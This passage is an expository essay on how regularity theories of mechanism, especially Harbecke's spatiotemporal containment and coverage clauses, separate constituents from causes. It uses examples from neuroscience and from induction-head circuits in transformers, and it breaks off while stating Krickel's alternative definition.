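# Telling constituents from causes by location in space and time, in mechanisms and in transformers

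## Parts, causes and the regularities they share

In the philosophy of science, a mechanism is a set of things whose organised activities produce or maintain something that needs explaining. The muscle and valves of a heart form a mechanism for pumping blood. The pumping is the *phenomenon*, the activity or behaviour that a mechanistic explanation is meant to explain. The closing of a valve is a *constituent* of the pumping, which means it is an activity of a component in the mechanism that makes up the phenomenon. Philosophers call the relation between a constituent and the phenomenon *constitution*, or "constitutive relevance".

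Constitution is easy to confuse with causation because both appear in observations as regularities. A heart's strong pumping regularly occurs with the firm closing of its valves, which is part of the pumping. It also regularly occurs with a release of adrenaline from the glands above the kidneys, which is a cause of the pumping but not part of it. Philosophers who analyse both relations as kinds of regularity therefore need another way to separate them. One proposal is that a constituent's instances lie within the phenomenon's instances in space and time, whereas a cause may lie outside them. This seems simple to apply to a heart, but it is harder to apply to a transformer, the type of neural network that underlies current language models, because the early steps of its computation lie inside the process that produces a word and also cause the later steps.

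### Looking back and looking inside

Stuart Glennan's 1996 definition of a mechanism was arguably the first of the recent ones, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science*. He defined a mechanism as a complex system that produces a behaviour through the interaction of its parts under direct causal laws. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar definition to neural networks: entities and activities, organised to produce or maintain a phenomenon. Both definitions allow for causation inside the mechanism. A heart valve closes because the pressure around it changes, so one constituent of the pumping causes another. The same activity can therefore cause one thing and be a constituent of another, so a theory has to specify which relation holds for each pair rather than sort activities into causes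 and constituents.

The two relations go with two kinds of explanation. In 1984 Wesley Salmon distinguished tracing an event's causal history (the "etiological" aspect of explanation) from describing the internal causal mechanisms that account for its nature (the "constitutive" aspect), as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* recounts. In the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's example, explaining how children develop the capacity to recall episodes requires earlier causes, such as the development of the hippocampus and interactions with parents, while explaining how human beings encode episodic memories requires the working parts, what each of them does, and how they are arranged in space and time.

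Carl Craver's *Explaining the Brain* (2007) made constitutive explanation a central topic. He holds that a good constitutive explanation describes all the components relevant to the phenomenon and only those. Baumgartner and Casini (2025), in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*, quote his example of something that happens in the right place at the right time but is not a constituent. Blood flow in the brain increases when a person performs a cognitive task, but preventing the increase would not stop the person from performing the task, so Craver excludes it from the mechanism.

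Petri Ylikoski thinks that talk of "behaviour" blurs the contrast between causal and constitutive explanation. In *Causal and constitutive explanation compared*, Ylikoski uses the example of a fragile glass. The glass's history explains how it became fragile, and a triggering event such as a hammer blow explains why it broke. Its molecules and their bonds explain what makes it fragile, and only this explanation is constitutive. Ylikoski concludes that constitutive explanations address capacities, while causal explanations address events, and that constitution takes no time, so a change in the molecular structure changes the fragility in the same instant. Craver's phenomena, by contrast, are activities, which start and stop and happen somewhere. The regularity theories of constitution also deal with activities, so one can ask within them whether one activity lies inside another.

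### Minimal conditions

Regularity theories build on two notions from elementary logic. A set of factors is a *minimally sufficient condition* for an outcome if the factors together guarantee the outcome but would not if any one of them were dropped. For example, suppose an office worker eats at the canteen on weekdays and at a café at weekends, and gets a hot lunch if and only if the place she goes to is open. "It is a weekday and the canteen is open" is minimally sufficient for her hot lunch, and so is "It is the weekend and the café is open". "It is a weekday, the canteen is open and it is raining" is sufficient but not minimally so, because the rain can be dropped.

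So, perhaps surprisingly, is "the canteen is open and the café is open". Those two facts guarantee a hot lunch whatever the day, and neither does so alone. But on a Tuesday the café has nothing to do with her lunch, and a theory that read causes off every minimally sufficient condition would count the open café among the causes of Tuesday's meal. The second notion removes the mistake. A *minimally necessary disjunction* is a list of alternatives such that at least one holds whenever the outcome occurs, and such that no alternative can be struck off without leaving some occurrence uncovered. Here "both places are open" can go, since every day is either a weekday or part of a weekend, and the other two alternatives already cover every lunch. With * for "and", + for "or" and ~ for "not", what remains is

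weekday\*canteen open + ~weekday\*café open ↔ hot lunch

Baumgartner and Falk, in *Boolean Difference-Making*, credit C. D. Broad (1930) with the idea that only conditions free of redundancy track causation, and J. L. Mackie (1974) with its best-known version. Gerd Graßhoff and Michael May (2001) then made it precise by restricting causal interpretation to minimally necessary disjunctions of minimally sufficient conditions. The formula for the lunch has that form and doesn't refer to time, place, or parts and wholes.

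This omission became important when Jens Harbecke (2010) and Mark Couch (2011) applied the same tools to constitution. Mierau, Harbecke and Schmidt (2024) take the same approach in *A Boolean Inferential Approach to Mechanistic Models in Cognitive Science and Biology*. They define a constituent, like a cause, as a member of a minimally sufficient condition, but the condition is now for the phenomenon that the mechanism makes up.

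### One table, two structures

Suppose Anna and Ben share a flat with thin walls. Their neighbour knocks on the wall whenever both sing, and only then. When both sing, they are also performing a duet. Let A stand for "Anna sings the upper part", B for "Ben sings the lower part", and E for the outcome.

| A: Anna sings | B: Ben sings | E, read as "the neighbour knocks" | E, read as "a duet is under way" |
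|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | yes |
| yes | no | no | no |
| no | yes | no | no |
| no | no | no | no |

Both outcome columns satisfy A\*B ↔ E, meaning that E occurs if and only if A and B both occur. In both, A\*B is minimally sufficient for E, and no other condition is needed to account for any case of E. But Anna's singing is an earlier cause of the knocking and a part of the duet. Without the headings, nobody could tell which column was the knocking and which was the duet.

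A richer table would not help. The modern regularity theory of causation requires at least two different minimally sufficient conditions of an effect. If the neighbour also knocks when a dog barks, the formula becomes A\*B + C ↔ E. But a duet can also be under way because a second pair of singers has taken over, and that gives a formula of the same form. Constituted things often have such alternatives. Ylikoski points out that two objects can have the same capacity because of different underlying structures, which philosophers call multiple realisation.

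The cases differ in what could happen. A friend could hold the neighbour's arm, so that both people sing and no knock follows, but nobody could let both parts sound together and prevent the duet. Ylikoski similarly holds that cause and effect can be distinct existences, whereas a constituted thing and its basis cannot. But a table doesn't show this difference, because it records only the combinations that occur. As long as no friend interferes, it has no row with two voices and no knock, just as it has no row with two voices and no duet.

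Mierau, Harbecke and Schmidt showed that existing software has the same limit. They constructed a mechanism with three levels and generated a table of yes-or-no data for the lower two, with seven factors at the bottom level and three at the middle level. They then analysed the table with two causal inference packages, Qualitative Comparative Analysis (QCA), which comes from comparative social science, and Coincidence Analysis (CNA), which was designed around the regularity theory of causation. QCA returned 32 candidate equivalences and CNA returned 160 solutions. None was a multi-level model, which would give both the causes of a factor and its constituents.

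One of the CNA solutions that Mierau and colleagues print has the same structure as the example of the duet and the knock. In one formula, a pair of bottom-level factors is the condition for a third bottom-level factor, which the pair causes. In another, the same pair is the condition for a factor on the level above, which the pair helps to make up. The two formulas have the same form, and CNA treats both as causal.

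Mierau and colleagues gave the packages an ordering under which upper-level factors could not cause lower-level ones. This still allowed solutions in which factors from different levels jointly "cause" something, which makes no sense in a theory that confines causation to single levels. A stricter ordering, under which causes must always rank below their effects, would have ruled out every causal relation within a level.

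The experiment used noise-free data from a single invented structure, and neither program was built for constitution, so the figures 32 and 160 have no significance beyond this example. The general conclusion rests on the logic. If causal and constitutive regularities have the same form, no procedure that uses only their form can tell them apart. Mierau and colleagues therefore conclude that a researcher must assign factors to levels using information from outside the data. Their own script, mLCA, requires this assignment and relies on it to separate causes from potential constituents. When every factor in a condition belongs to one level, the script classes the equivalence as causal if the outcome is on that level too, and as potentially constitutive if the outcome is on the next level up. It discards all other equivalences.

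Even with labelled columns, a table can fit more than one causal structure. The last factor on the bottom level of the invented mechanism has four interchangeable conditions. The table fits both the one that describes a chain, in which early factors act through intermediate ones, and another in which the early factors act on the outcome directly.

Location is a natural criterion to try for a researcher who has to assign levels. The singing happens where and when the duet does, while the knock comes from the other side of the wall, a moment after the second voice joins in. Harbecke's theory makes this contrast part of the definition of constitution by requiring that the instances of constituents lie within an instance of the phenomenon.

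### A forward pass and two attention heads

Parts and causes can also be hard to tell apart in trained neural networks. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) describes several uses of the label "mechanistic interpretability". The narrowest technical use is the study of the causal mechanisms that lead from a network's input to its output through its intermediate states.

A transformer language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. One run from the input tokens to that prediction is a *forward pass*. Each token's place in the input is its *token position*. For every position the model keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, which at the start encodes little more than the token and its position. The model then applies a stack of *layers*, each of which reads the vectors and adds something to them. The vector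 at a position, as it is updated from layer to layer, is called its *residual stream*. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into probabilities for the next token.

Information moves between positions through *attention heads*, of which a layer usually has several. Write xᵢ for the vector at position i. A head working at position i computes a "query" from xᵢ and compares it with a "key" computed from the vector at each position j up to and including i. The better the match, the larger the weight wᵢⱼ that position j receives, and the weights add up to 1. To say that the head *attends* to position j is to say that wᵢⱼ is large. Apart from some rescaling, the head then makes the change

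new xᵢ = xᵢ + Σⱼ wᵢⱼ · M xⱼ

where M is a matrix, learned in training, that determines what the head copies. If a layer has several heads, their contributions add up. All of them read the vectors as they stood when the layer began, so a head cannot use what another head in its own layer has just written. A head in a later layer can.

Two layers of this kind are enough to continue the sequence "A B … A" with "B". (The letters now stand for tokens, such as "Ada" and "Lovelace", rather than singers.) *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) describes this mechanism and studies it in a very small model, whose two layers each contain one attention head and nothing else. In the first layer, a *previous-token head* attends from each position to the one before it. At B's position, it adds information about A, so the vector there encodes "B, preceded by A". In the second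 layer, an *induction head* works at the final position, where the second A stands. Its query matches the key of any position marked "preceded by A", so it attends to B's position and copies B into the vector at the final position, which the model uses to make its prediction. One layer would not be enough, because B's position and the second A's position initially share no information.

Training produces this arrangement without anyone designing it. In the experiments of *Gaussian Match-and-Copy* (2026), the prediction error dropped at around step 200, just as the first-layer heads specialised in looking one position back and the second-layer heads in finding the token after the earlier match. The scheme can also handle longer matches. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026) sets the weights of a two-layer transformer by hand so that several first-layer heads each copy a token from a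 different distance back, which lets the second layer compare whole strings of preceding tokens. The two-head circuit simplifies what real models do, since larger models spread the work across more heads. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) counts 13 to 15 induction heads in ordinary models with 1.7 billion parameters, on random sequences at a length setting of 128.

A researcher could switch off either head of the small model and test it on random tokens, where only copying can produce B, except by chance. The model would then continue with B if and only if both heads were working. The results match the table for the two singers, with the previous-token head in Anna's place and the induction head in Ben's.

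Researchers use the term "induction head" in different ways, so the term does not settle whether the previous-token head's activity is a part of the behaviour or a cause of it. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* describes induction heads as composed of two attention layers, which would make the first-layer copying a component of the induction head itself, and *Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) likewise treats the copying subcircuit as constituting the first layer of induction heads. *Gaussian Match-and-Copy* reserves the name for the second-layer heads and treats previous-token heads as a separate type that has to come earlier. Nobody disputes the sequence of events, but it gives some support to both readings. The previous-token head marks B's position during the forward pass that leads from "A B … A" to "B", which is a reason to count the marking as part of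 what the model does when it continues the sequence. But the marking is over before the induction head begins, and the induction head would have nothing to find without it, so one would ordinarily call it a cause.

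## The inclusion condition stated exactly

Harbecke first published his definition of constitution in *Mechanistic Constitution in Neurobiological Explanations* (2010) and revised its wording in *Regularity Constitution and the Location of Mechanistic Levels* (2014). It relates types of activity, such as the closing of a heart valve, rather than single events. Let φ be a candidate constituent and ψ the phenomenon, and let X₁, X₂ and so on be combinations of further types. Then φ constitutes ψ if and only if

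(i) φ belongs to a minimally sufficient condition φ\*X₁ of ψ;

(ii) φ\*X₁ is one alternative in a disjunction φ\*X₁ + X₂ + … + Xₙ, in which every alternative is minimally sufficient for ψ and which as a whole is minimally necessary for ψ;

(iii) if φ and X₁ occur together, then (a) their instances are part of an instance of ψ, and (b) this instance of ψ is part of the fusion of their instances.

Clauses (i) and (ii) are the conditions from the regularity theory of causation. Anna's singing meets them for both the duet and the knock. Only clause (iii) concerns place and time. Part (a), the *containment clause*, requires the constituents to lie inside the phenomenon. Part (b), the *coverage clause*, requires the phenomenon to extend no further than the constituents taken together.

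In 2010 the two halves were separate conditions. Harbecke merged them after a referee pointed out an ambiguity in the "if … then" of clause (iii). He doesn't spell out the competing readings, but the split presumably left it unclear whether coverage still depended on the "if". If it didn't, every duet would have to lie within the singing of Anna and Ben, even one sung by another pair in another town. No phenomenon could then have two alternative mechanisms, although clause (ii) explicitly allows them. In the 2014 wording both halves follow a single "if", so coverage applies only to the instance of ψ that contains this φ and this X₁.

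### Regions as the only individuals

Clause (iii) uses "part" and "fusion", and it isn't obvious what they mean for activities. Harbecke responds by admitting only one kind of individual, regions of space and time. A region is a place during a period, such as the living room from 8:00 to 8:03. Where Craver would speak of a receptor and its activation, Harbecke speaks of a region with the property of hosting an active receptor. He jokingly calls the results "compactivities", because each merges a component with its activity. A type is then the set of all regions that have a given property.

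"Hosting" needs a narrow sense here, which Harbecke leaves implicit. A rat's cage contains the rat's active receptors. If the whole cage counted as an instance of "hosts an active receptor", containment would fail, because the cage does not lie within the region where the rat's remembering occurs. An instance must therefore be exactly the region that the receptor's activity occupies.

For the relation between regions Harbecke relies on general extensional mereology, a standard formal theory of parts and wholes. Clause (iii) uses only a little of it:

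- Every region is part of itself, and a part of a part is a part.
- If two regions are parts of each other, they are the same region.
- Any two regions have a *fusion*, which has both as parts and has no part that lies clear of both of them.

Regions have a fusion however scattered they are. For example, Anna's corner of the living room this evening and a café table last Tuesday have a fusion, although nothing of interest happens in it. This is why the condition "if φ and X₁ occur together" matters. Harbecke explains it as occurrence in the same region or in "co-located" ones, but doesn't specify how close two regions have to be to count as co-located.

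### Containment and coverage in numbers

Suppose Anna and Ben stand side by side in the living room. Anna occupies the space from metre 0 to 1 and Ben the space from metre 1 to 2, while the neighbour's side of the wall begins at metre 3. The duet lasts from minute 0 to 3. The table compares the region of the singing with the region of the outcome in four cases.

| Case | Region of the singing | Region of the outcome | Containment | Coverage |
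|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duet, sung without a break | metres 0–2, minutes 0–3 | metres 0–2, minutes 0–3 | holds | holds |
| Duet with a silent middle minute | metres 0–2, minutes 0–1 and 2–3 | metres 0–2, minutes 0–3 | holds | fails |
| Duet, with Anna starting a minute early | metres 0–1, minutes −1 to 3, and metres 1–2, minutes 0–3 | metres 0–2, minutes 0–3 | fails | holds |
| Neighbour's knock | metres 0–2, minutes 0–3 | metres 3–4, minute 1 | fails | fails |

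Containment applies to each constituent, so Anna's singing and Ben's must each lie inside the duet. Coverage applies only to the whole set, so Anna's singing can still be a constituent although it fills only half of the duet's region, because Ben's fills the other half. Harbecke accordingly distinguishes *partial constitution*, the relation of a single type to the phenomenon, from *complete constitution*, the relation of a full set of types on one level to the phenomenon.

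When a clause fails, one can change the list of constituents or redraw a region. If the silent minute turns out to contain a piano interlude, the pianist's playing belongs on the list. Alternatively, one could treat the duet as two sung stretches with a gap between them. Similarly, one could exclude Anna's early minute by counting only her singing from minute 0 onwards as the relevant activity. The clauses give a definite result only after someone has settled where each activity begins and ends.

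The knock fails both containment and coverage, but containment alone is enough to exclude it and other ordinary outside causes. Coverage excludes some causes inside the phenomenon. For example, the push on the first domino, together with the way the dominoes stand, guarantees that the whole row falls. If the fall of the row includes the push, the push satisfies containment. But the push and whatever else is happening at that moment do not fill the time that the row takes to fall, so coverage rules out such a brief trigger as a complete constituting condition. This requirement also creates a problem for systems whose constituents work one after another.

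The two halves, containment and coverage, are easy to confuse. Harbecke (2018), in *Two challenges for a boolean approach to constitutive inference*, repeats the definition with both halves but explains clause (iii) as requiring the phenomenon to occupy at least as much space and time as its complete mechanism. That requirement follows from containment. Coverage requires the reverse, that the mechanism occupy at least as much space and time as the phenomenon, and Harbecke's 2014 explanation states it this way.

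### From receptor to memory

Harbecke's main example is the explanation of spatial learning in rats. In the Morris water maze, a rat swims in a pool until it learns where a hidden platform lies. Damage to the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, impairs this learning. Pyramidal cells in the hippocampus undergo *long-term potentiation*, a lasting strengthening of their synapses after intense stimulation. Potentiation involves NMDA receptors, which are channels in the cell membrane. When Richard Morris and his colleagues (1986) gave rats a drug that blocks these receptors, it impaired their spatial learning much as hippocampal damage does.

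Let F be the activation of NMDA receptors, G the potentiation of the pyramidal cells, H the generation of a spatial map in the hippocampus, and I the development of spatial memory. Harbecke reconstructs the explanation as three linked claims:

F\*X₁ + Y₁ ⇒ G

G\*X₂ + Y₂ ⇒ H

H\*X₃ + Y₃ ⇒ I

The arrow abbreviates clauses (i) to (iii). Each X stands for further types that must accompany the named one, and each Y for any alternative conditions. At the start of research, the Xs and Ys are mostly unknown. If experiments identify two more receptor activities, F₁ and F₂, that must accompany F, the first line becomes F\*F₁\*F₂\*X₁′ + Y₁ ⇒ G, where X₁′ stands for the remaining types. If no others are needed, X₁′ drops out.

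The first line best illustrates what each half of clause (iii) requires, because the biology is well known. At rest, magnesium ions block the NMDA channel. A burst of high-frequency stimulation changes the voltage across the membrane and drives the magnesium out, so calcium flows into the cell. The calcium activates enzymes, which add new receptors to the membrane or make existing ones more sensitive. The synapse then responds more strongly for up to several hours.

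Containment requires the region of each receptor's activation to lie inside the region of the potentiation. The activation meets this condition in space, since the receptors sit at the synapses that grow stronger. Whether it meets the condition in time depends on what "long-term potentiation" refers to. If the term refers to the whole process from the burst of stimulation onwards, the activation falls inside. But Harbecke introduces potentiation as "an enhancement in synaptic efficacy following a high-frequency stimulation". On that description, the activation comes at least partly before the enhancement and looks like one of its causes.

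Suppose, with invented numbers, that the receptors are active from second 0 to second 1 and that the potentiation, taken as the whole process, runs from second 0 to second 10,000. F then fills one ten-thousandth of the time, and coverage requires something in X₁ to fill the rest. The natural candidate is the continued working of the added or more sensitive receptors. In Harbecke's own paraphrase, potentiation occurs in the same place and at the same time as F and its companions. That can only be true if the companions include these later activities as well as the events that accompany the opening of the channels.

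At the last step, from map to memory, coverage limits how far the phenomenon may extend. Harbecke's first reason for adding coverage is that it would be strange if a set of neural mechanisms constituted a rat's learning, yet the learning took place partly outside the rat. If the learning did extend outside the rat's body, something out there would have to be among its constituents.

### When a type is identical to its constituents

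His other reason is that coverage yields a test for reduction, that is, for whether a phenomenon is the same thing as its constituents. Suppose research on potentiation is complete, that F\*F₁\*F₂ guarantees G with nothing left over, and that no alternative condition exists, so that Y₁ is empty. Then:

1. Take any region r in which F, F₁ and F₂ jointly occur. By containment, r is part of some region s that is an instance of G.
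2. By coverage, s is part of r.
3. Regions that are parts of each other are the same region, so r is s. Every instance of the combination is an instance of G.
4. Since no alternative condition exists, G never occurs without the combination. Every instance of G is therefore an instance of the combination.
5. The two types have exactly the same instances, and this is so by law and not by accident. Harbecke concludes that G and F\*F₁\*F₂ are one type under two names.

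Without coverage, the argument stops at step 1, because the potentiation might reach beyond the region of its constituents, and two sets of regions with different members cannot be the same type. Step 4 tacitly assumes that clause (ii) is local, meaning that the combination occurs where the potentiation does. Step 5 relies on a contested view of identity, which Harbecke takes from the philosopher D. H. Mellor. On this view, water is H₂O because, given the laws of nature, anything that is one is the other. David Lewis held the stricter view that two types are identical only if they coincide in every possible world, so a follower of Lewis could accept steps 1 to 4 and still reject the conclusion.

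The test gives a negative result if there is a second condition, and Harbecke thinks there is one, citing Grover and Teyler (1992) on long-term potentiation that does not depend on NMDA receptors. Y₁ is then not empty, G can occur without F\*F₁\*F₂, and the two types are distinct. Under further rules in Harbecke's paper, potentiation then belongs to a strictly higher level than the activation of the receptors. If Y₁ were empty, they would be at the same level.

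Harbecke places the NMDA-independent potentiation in the hippocampal area CA3, but the title of Grover and Teyler's paper, as he lists it, names CA1. The difference matters because he describes G both as potentiation in CA1 cells and as potentiation in hippocampal pyramidal cells generally. A finding in either area would supply an alternative condition for the general description, but a finding in CA3 would be irrelevant to the narrower one because it would concern a different phenomenon. The argument against identity therefore holds under both descriptions only if the finding concerns CA1, as the title indicates.

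The positive answer is harder to obtain because no number of ordinary cases proves that Y₁ is empty, while one well-documented exception shows that it is not. Harbecke therefore says that G could be identified with its constituents once neurobiology is complete.

Even when the test fails for types, coverage implies that whenever a complete set of constituents occurs, its fused region is the region of the phenomenon. This follows from steps 1 to 3, which do not depend on Y₁ being empty. Regions are the only individuals in Harbecke's theory, so an episode of potentiation and its fused set of activities are one individual that belongs to two types. A single receptor's activation is only part of that individual.

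### Parthood in other theories

Couch developed his regularity account independently, as Harbecke acknowledges. Harbecke (2018) describes the core of the regularity account as the claim that components and their activities are non-redundantly sufficient for the phenomenon and that their instances are parts of it. This core amounts to containment, and a regularity theorist could accept it without also accepting coverage.

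Craver's 2007 theory does not rely on regularities or require coverage, but it too requires parthood. In the passage Harbecke quotes, Craver requires that x be part of y, that some change to x's activity change y's, and that some change to y's activity change x's. In a moving car, easing off the accelerator slows the engine and with it the car, and extra friction on the car makes the engine work harder. Parthood is needed because separate things often influence each other. A heater and a thermostat do, and only the parthood requirement keeps either from counting as a constituent of what the other does.

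*An Abductive Theory of Constitution* (Baumgartner and Casini, 2017) requires that every joint occurrence of a phenomenon's constituents be part of an instance of the phenomenon, and combines this with a condition about shared causes. It notes that most writers on mechanisms use "part" in a metaphysically *thin* sense, in which x is part of y if the region x occupies lies within the region y occupies. For the formal details it refers to ground mereology, whose rules are that everything is part of itself, that a part of a thing's part is also part of that thing, and that if x and y are parts of each other, they are identical. These rules are enough for containment, but they do not guarantee that fusions exist. Harbecke's coverage clause mentions a fusion, so it needs a richer theory that does.

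The thin sense causes a difficulty when it is applied to things rather than regions. A statue and the clay it consists of fill the same region, so each is a thin part of the other, and the rule about mutual parts makes them identical. Many philosophers deny that they are identical, since the clay can survive being squashed and the statue cannot. Harbecke avoids the difficulty by having no individuals besides regions. Baumgartner and Casini assume that phenomena are not identical to their constituents, so they don't need a clause meant to make such identities provable.

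Constitution requires more than containment in all of these theories. Baumgartner and Casini illustrate this with a cruising car. The running engine, the transmission of momentum to the axle and the turning wheels are constituents of the cruise. The air conditioning and the ashtray are also inside the car but contribute nothing to its movement. Harbecke's clause (i) excludes the ashtray because the other factors guarantee the cruise without it.

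Coverage then raises a question about the space the ashtray takes up. If the cruise occupies the whole volume of the car, the constituents have to fill that volume, and the engine, axle and wheels don't. Harbecke could reply that the region of the cruise has an ashtray-shaped hole in it. He could also look for a constituent that covers the gap, such as the forward motion of the car's body as a whole, if this is not just the cruise over again. Neither reply follows from the definition, and both seem to fit the region to the clause. A theory with containment alone can leave the exact outline of the cruise vague, as long as the engine is clearly inside it. A drawback of Harbecke's test for identity is that it needs a phenomenon with an exact outline.

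### Entities inside entities, processes inside processes

Parthood can relate two entities, as in "the engine is part of the car", or two processes, as in "the running of the engine is part of the cruise". Craver's 2007 wording, that x is part of y, is about entities. Baumgartner and Casini's restatement requires both that the component be part of the system and that the component's activity be part of the system's activity.

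An entity can be part of a system even when its activity is not part of the process being explained. An engine that idled in the garage last night was part of the car then and is part of it now, but last night's idling is not part of today's cruise. An activity can also take place inside a system when the entity performing it is not part of that system. Many of the nerve fibres that reach the hippocampus belong to cells in a neighbouring region, the entorhinal cortex. Such a cell is not part of the hippocampus, since most of it lies elsewhere, but when it releases a transmitter at its far end, the release takes place inside the hippocampus. A researcher who asked only whether the cell was part of the hippocampus would exclude an activity that may well belong to the mechanism.

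Kaiser and Krickel (2016), in *The Metaphysics of Constitutive Mechanistic Phenomena*, think that a phenomenon is always an "object-involving occurrent", a combination of an object and a behaviour, process, event or state that involves it, such as a rat and its display of spatial memory. They add that a constituent and what it constitutes must occur at the same time. For processes, this has to mean that the constituent occurs during what it constitutes. A heart valve closes in a fraction of a beat, and it would be odd to deny that the closing is a constituent of the beat because it is shorter.

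Craver later came to see mixing the two relations as a mistake. In a 2021 paper quoted by Baumgartner and Casini (2025), he, Stuart Glennan and Mark Povich distinguish the spatial inclusion of entities in entities, which holds at a time, from the temporal inclusion of processes in processes. They criticise earlier diagrams of mechanisms, including Craver's own, for conflating the two. In their revised theory, a phenomenon is a process that leads from an input to an output, often without any well-defined object that performs it, and a constituent no longer has to be a spatial part of anything. They count this as a side benefit of the revision.

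Harbecke's definition applies only to processes, although the word does not appear in it. An NMDA receptor sits in its membrane before, during and after its activation, but the region that hosts the *active* receptor begins and ends with the activity. Clause (iii) requires that region to lie within the phenomenon in both time and space. A component therefore cannot satisfy the clause merely by being permanently located inside a system, and one that extends beyond the system can still satisfy it if the relevant activity stays inside.

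## Does overlap in space and time rule out causation?

Anna's singing lies inside the duet but outside the neighbour's knock. This difference in location shows that her singing does not cause the duet only if no event can have one of its own parts as a cause. Written out, the argument is:

1. Each instance of a constituent lies within an instance of its phenomenon, so the two overlap.
2. A cause and its effect are wholly distinct, which means that they have no part in common.
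3. Therefore, no instance of a constituent causes the instance of the phenomenon in which it lies.

The argument is valid, and premise 1 follows from the containment clause. But the conclusion is narrower than "constituents are not causes". One constituent may cause another, as when Anna's first note causes Ben to come in. Tonight's singing may also cause tomorrow's duet, if a friend asks to hear it again.

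Something that does not lie entirely within a phenomenon is not necessarily a cause of it either. If Anna starts singing a minute before the duet begins, her singing as a whole does not lie within the duet, so it is not a constituent. But it overlaps the duet, so under premise 2 it cannot be a cause. One has to divide her singing into the early minute, which may be a cause of the duet, and the rest, which may be a constituent.

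### Why causes and effects should be distinct

In 1748 David Hume defined a cause as an object "follow'd by another", where similar objects always have similar successors. *A reductive INUS theory of causation* (De Souter 2025) quotes this definition when introducing INUS theories, the regularity theories that descend from Mackie. Hume's wording already requires two objects, and in the same 1748 work he calls every effect a distinct event from its cause and infers that nobody can discover the effect by examining the cause alone. The duet fails this test, because anyone who knows that Anna is singing the upper part while Ben sings the lower one can work out that a duet is under way, without having observed what usually follows such singing.

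David Lewis made the requirement explicit, notably in his essay "Events" (1986). Kistler's *Constitution and Causation in Mechanisms* (2025) quotes a later passage in which Lewis says that a cause and its effect must not be identical, overlap, or imply one another. In one of Lewis's examples, speaking a whole sentence does not cause speaking its first half.

Lewis needs this restriction because he analyses causation in terms of what would otherwise have happened. Roughly, event B depends causally on event A if B would not have occurred without A. A speaker who had not uttered the first half of a sentence would not have uttered the whole sentence, so without the restriction, uttering the first half would count as a cause of uttering the whole.

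Statistical tests have the same problem. Rainfall in March correlates with rainfall over the year, but March's rain is part of the year's rain, so it does not cause it. Krickel, in *Saving the Mutual Manipulability Account of Constitutive Relevance*, cites Daniel Hausman and James Woodward (1999) for the general point that variables whose values share parts may be correlated even though the correlation has no causal explanation.

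According to Baumgartner and Gebharter's *Constitutive relevance, mutual manipulability, and fat-handedness*, Carl Craver and William Bechtel (2007) gave two reasons for treating constitution as non-causal. The first is that causation relates things that are not part and whole, which merely restates premise 2. The second is that causes come before their effects, whereas a phenomenon and its constituents change together. Krickel mentions another worry, that causation between part and whole would create loops in which something causes its own cause at the same moment. Ordinary feedback avoids this because each round comes later than the last.

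A stronger reason comes from Baumgartner and Casini, who pointed out in 2017 that causal influence takes time, so one can suppress an effect even after its cause has occurred. This is why a friend could still stop the knock, but not the duet, after both voices had sounded.

### Objections to the premise

Philosophers often assume that causes and effects don't overlap, but they seldom write this assumption into their theories. In 2017, Baumgartner and Casini inferred directly from the overlap between a phenomenon and its constituents that the two are not causally related. In 2025 they conceded that theories seldom include the assumption, and concluded that parthood gives only inconclusive support to the view that constitution is non-causal.

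This concession matters especially for regularity theories, because their minimality criteria do not refer to places or parts. By these criteria alone, the two voices count as causes of both the duet and the knock. A regularity theorist can restrict the criteria to factors whose instances are wholly distinct, but this restriction is an additional assumption that no table of regularities supports.

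Some philosophers treat constitution as a form of causation. Kistler lists Bert Leuridan (2012), Toby Friend (2019) and others who do, and quotes Friend's thesis that parts can cause their wholes. The thesis seems to fit ordinary speech, since people say that the push on the first domino made the row fall, even if they count the push as the beginning of the fall.

A defender of Friend's thesis can also ask what "distinct" means. If it means "not identical", the push is distinct from the fall, and premise 2 does not exclude it as a cause. If it means "without common parts", premise 2 does exclude it, but anyone who takes the dominoes example at face value will ask why a cause can't share parts with its effect.

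Leuridan argues that, under Woodward's interventionist theory of causation, constitution as Craver defines it would be two-way causation between levels. In Woodward's theory, roughly, X causes Y if one could change Y by intervening on X alone. Craver's theory of constitution requires such interventions in both directions, from part to whole and from whole to part, so the part and the whole would cause each other.

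Baumgartner and Gebharter agree that this follows if one drops the assumption that constitution is non-causal. They object that the resulting causal structure would be very unusual, because causes would overlap their effects, influence would pass instantly between levels, and each constituent would form a causal loop with the phenomenon. Most philosophers of mechanisms therefore keep the assumption, although such a structure could be strange without being impossible.

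Kistler questions whether Lewis's requirement applies to mechanisms at all. He argues that the atoms in a molecule are not parts of it in Lewis's formal sense, because they guarantee the existence of their fusion but not of the molecule, which also requires a bond between them. This shows that a molecule is more than the fusion of its atoms, but not that the molecule and an atom have nothing in common, since a whole can contain more than the parts one has listed. The argument also has little force against Harbecke, whose only individuals are regions, because a region that lies within another is part of it in the formal sense.

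Kistler leaves open whether parts can cause wholes. He notes that if some causation is instantaneous, the problem of telling constitution from causation becomes one of telling instantaneous causation from causation that takes time. So even if we called constitution "causation", we would still need to distinguish Anna's relation to the duet from her relation to the knock.

Showing that the two relations differ would not be enough either, since two different relations can hold between the same things. Amin argues in *The Philosopher's Error* that constitution does not prevent a whole from standing in another kind of relation to its parts. Excluding causation between a phenomenon and its constituents requires premise 2 or something equally strong.

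### Causing a later part of the phenomenon

One can accept premise 2 and still explain what people mean when they say that the push made the row fall. The push has no part in common with the rest of the fall, so it can cause the rest. Krickel bases a theory of constitution on this idea. In her theory, the activity of a component is constitutively relevant to a phenomenon if and only if

(i) it is a spatial part of the phenomenon;

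(ii) some temporal part of the phenomenon causes it; and

(iii) it causes some temporal part of the phenomenon.

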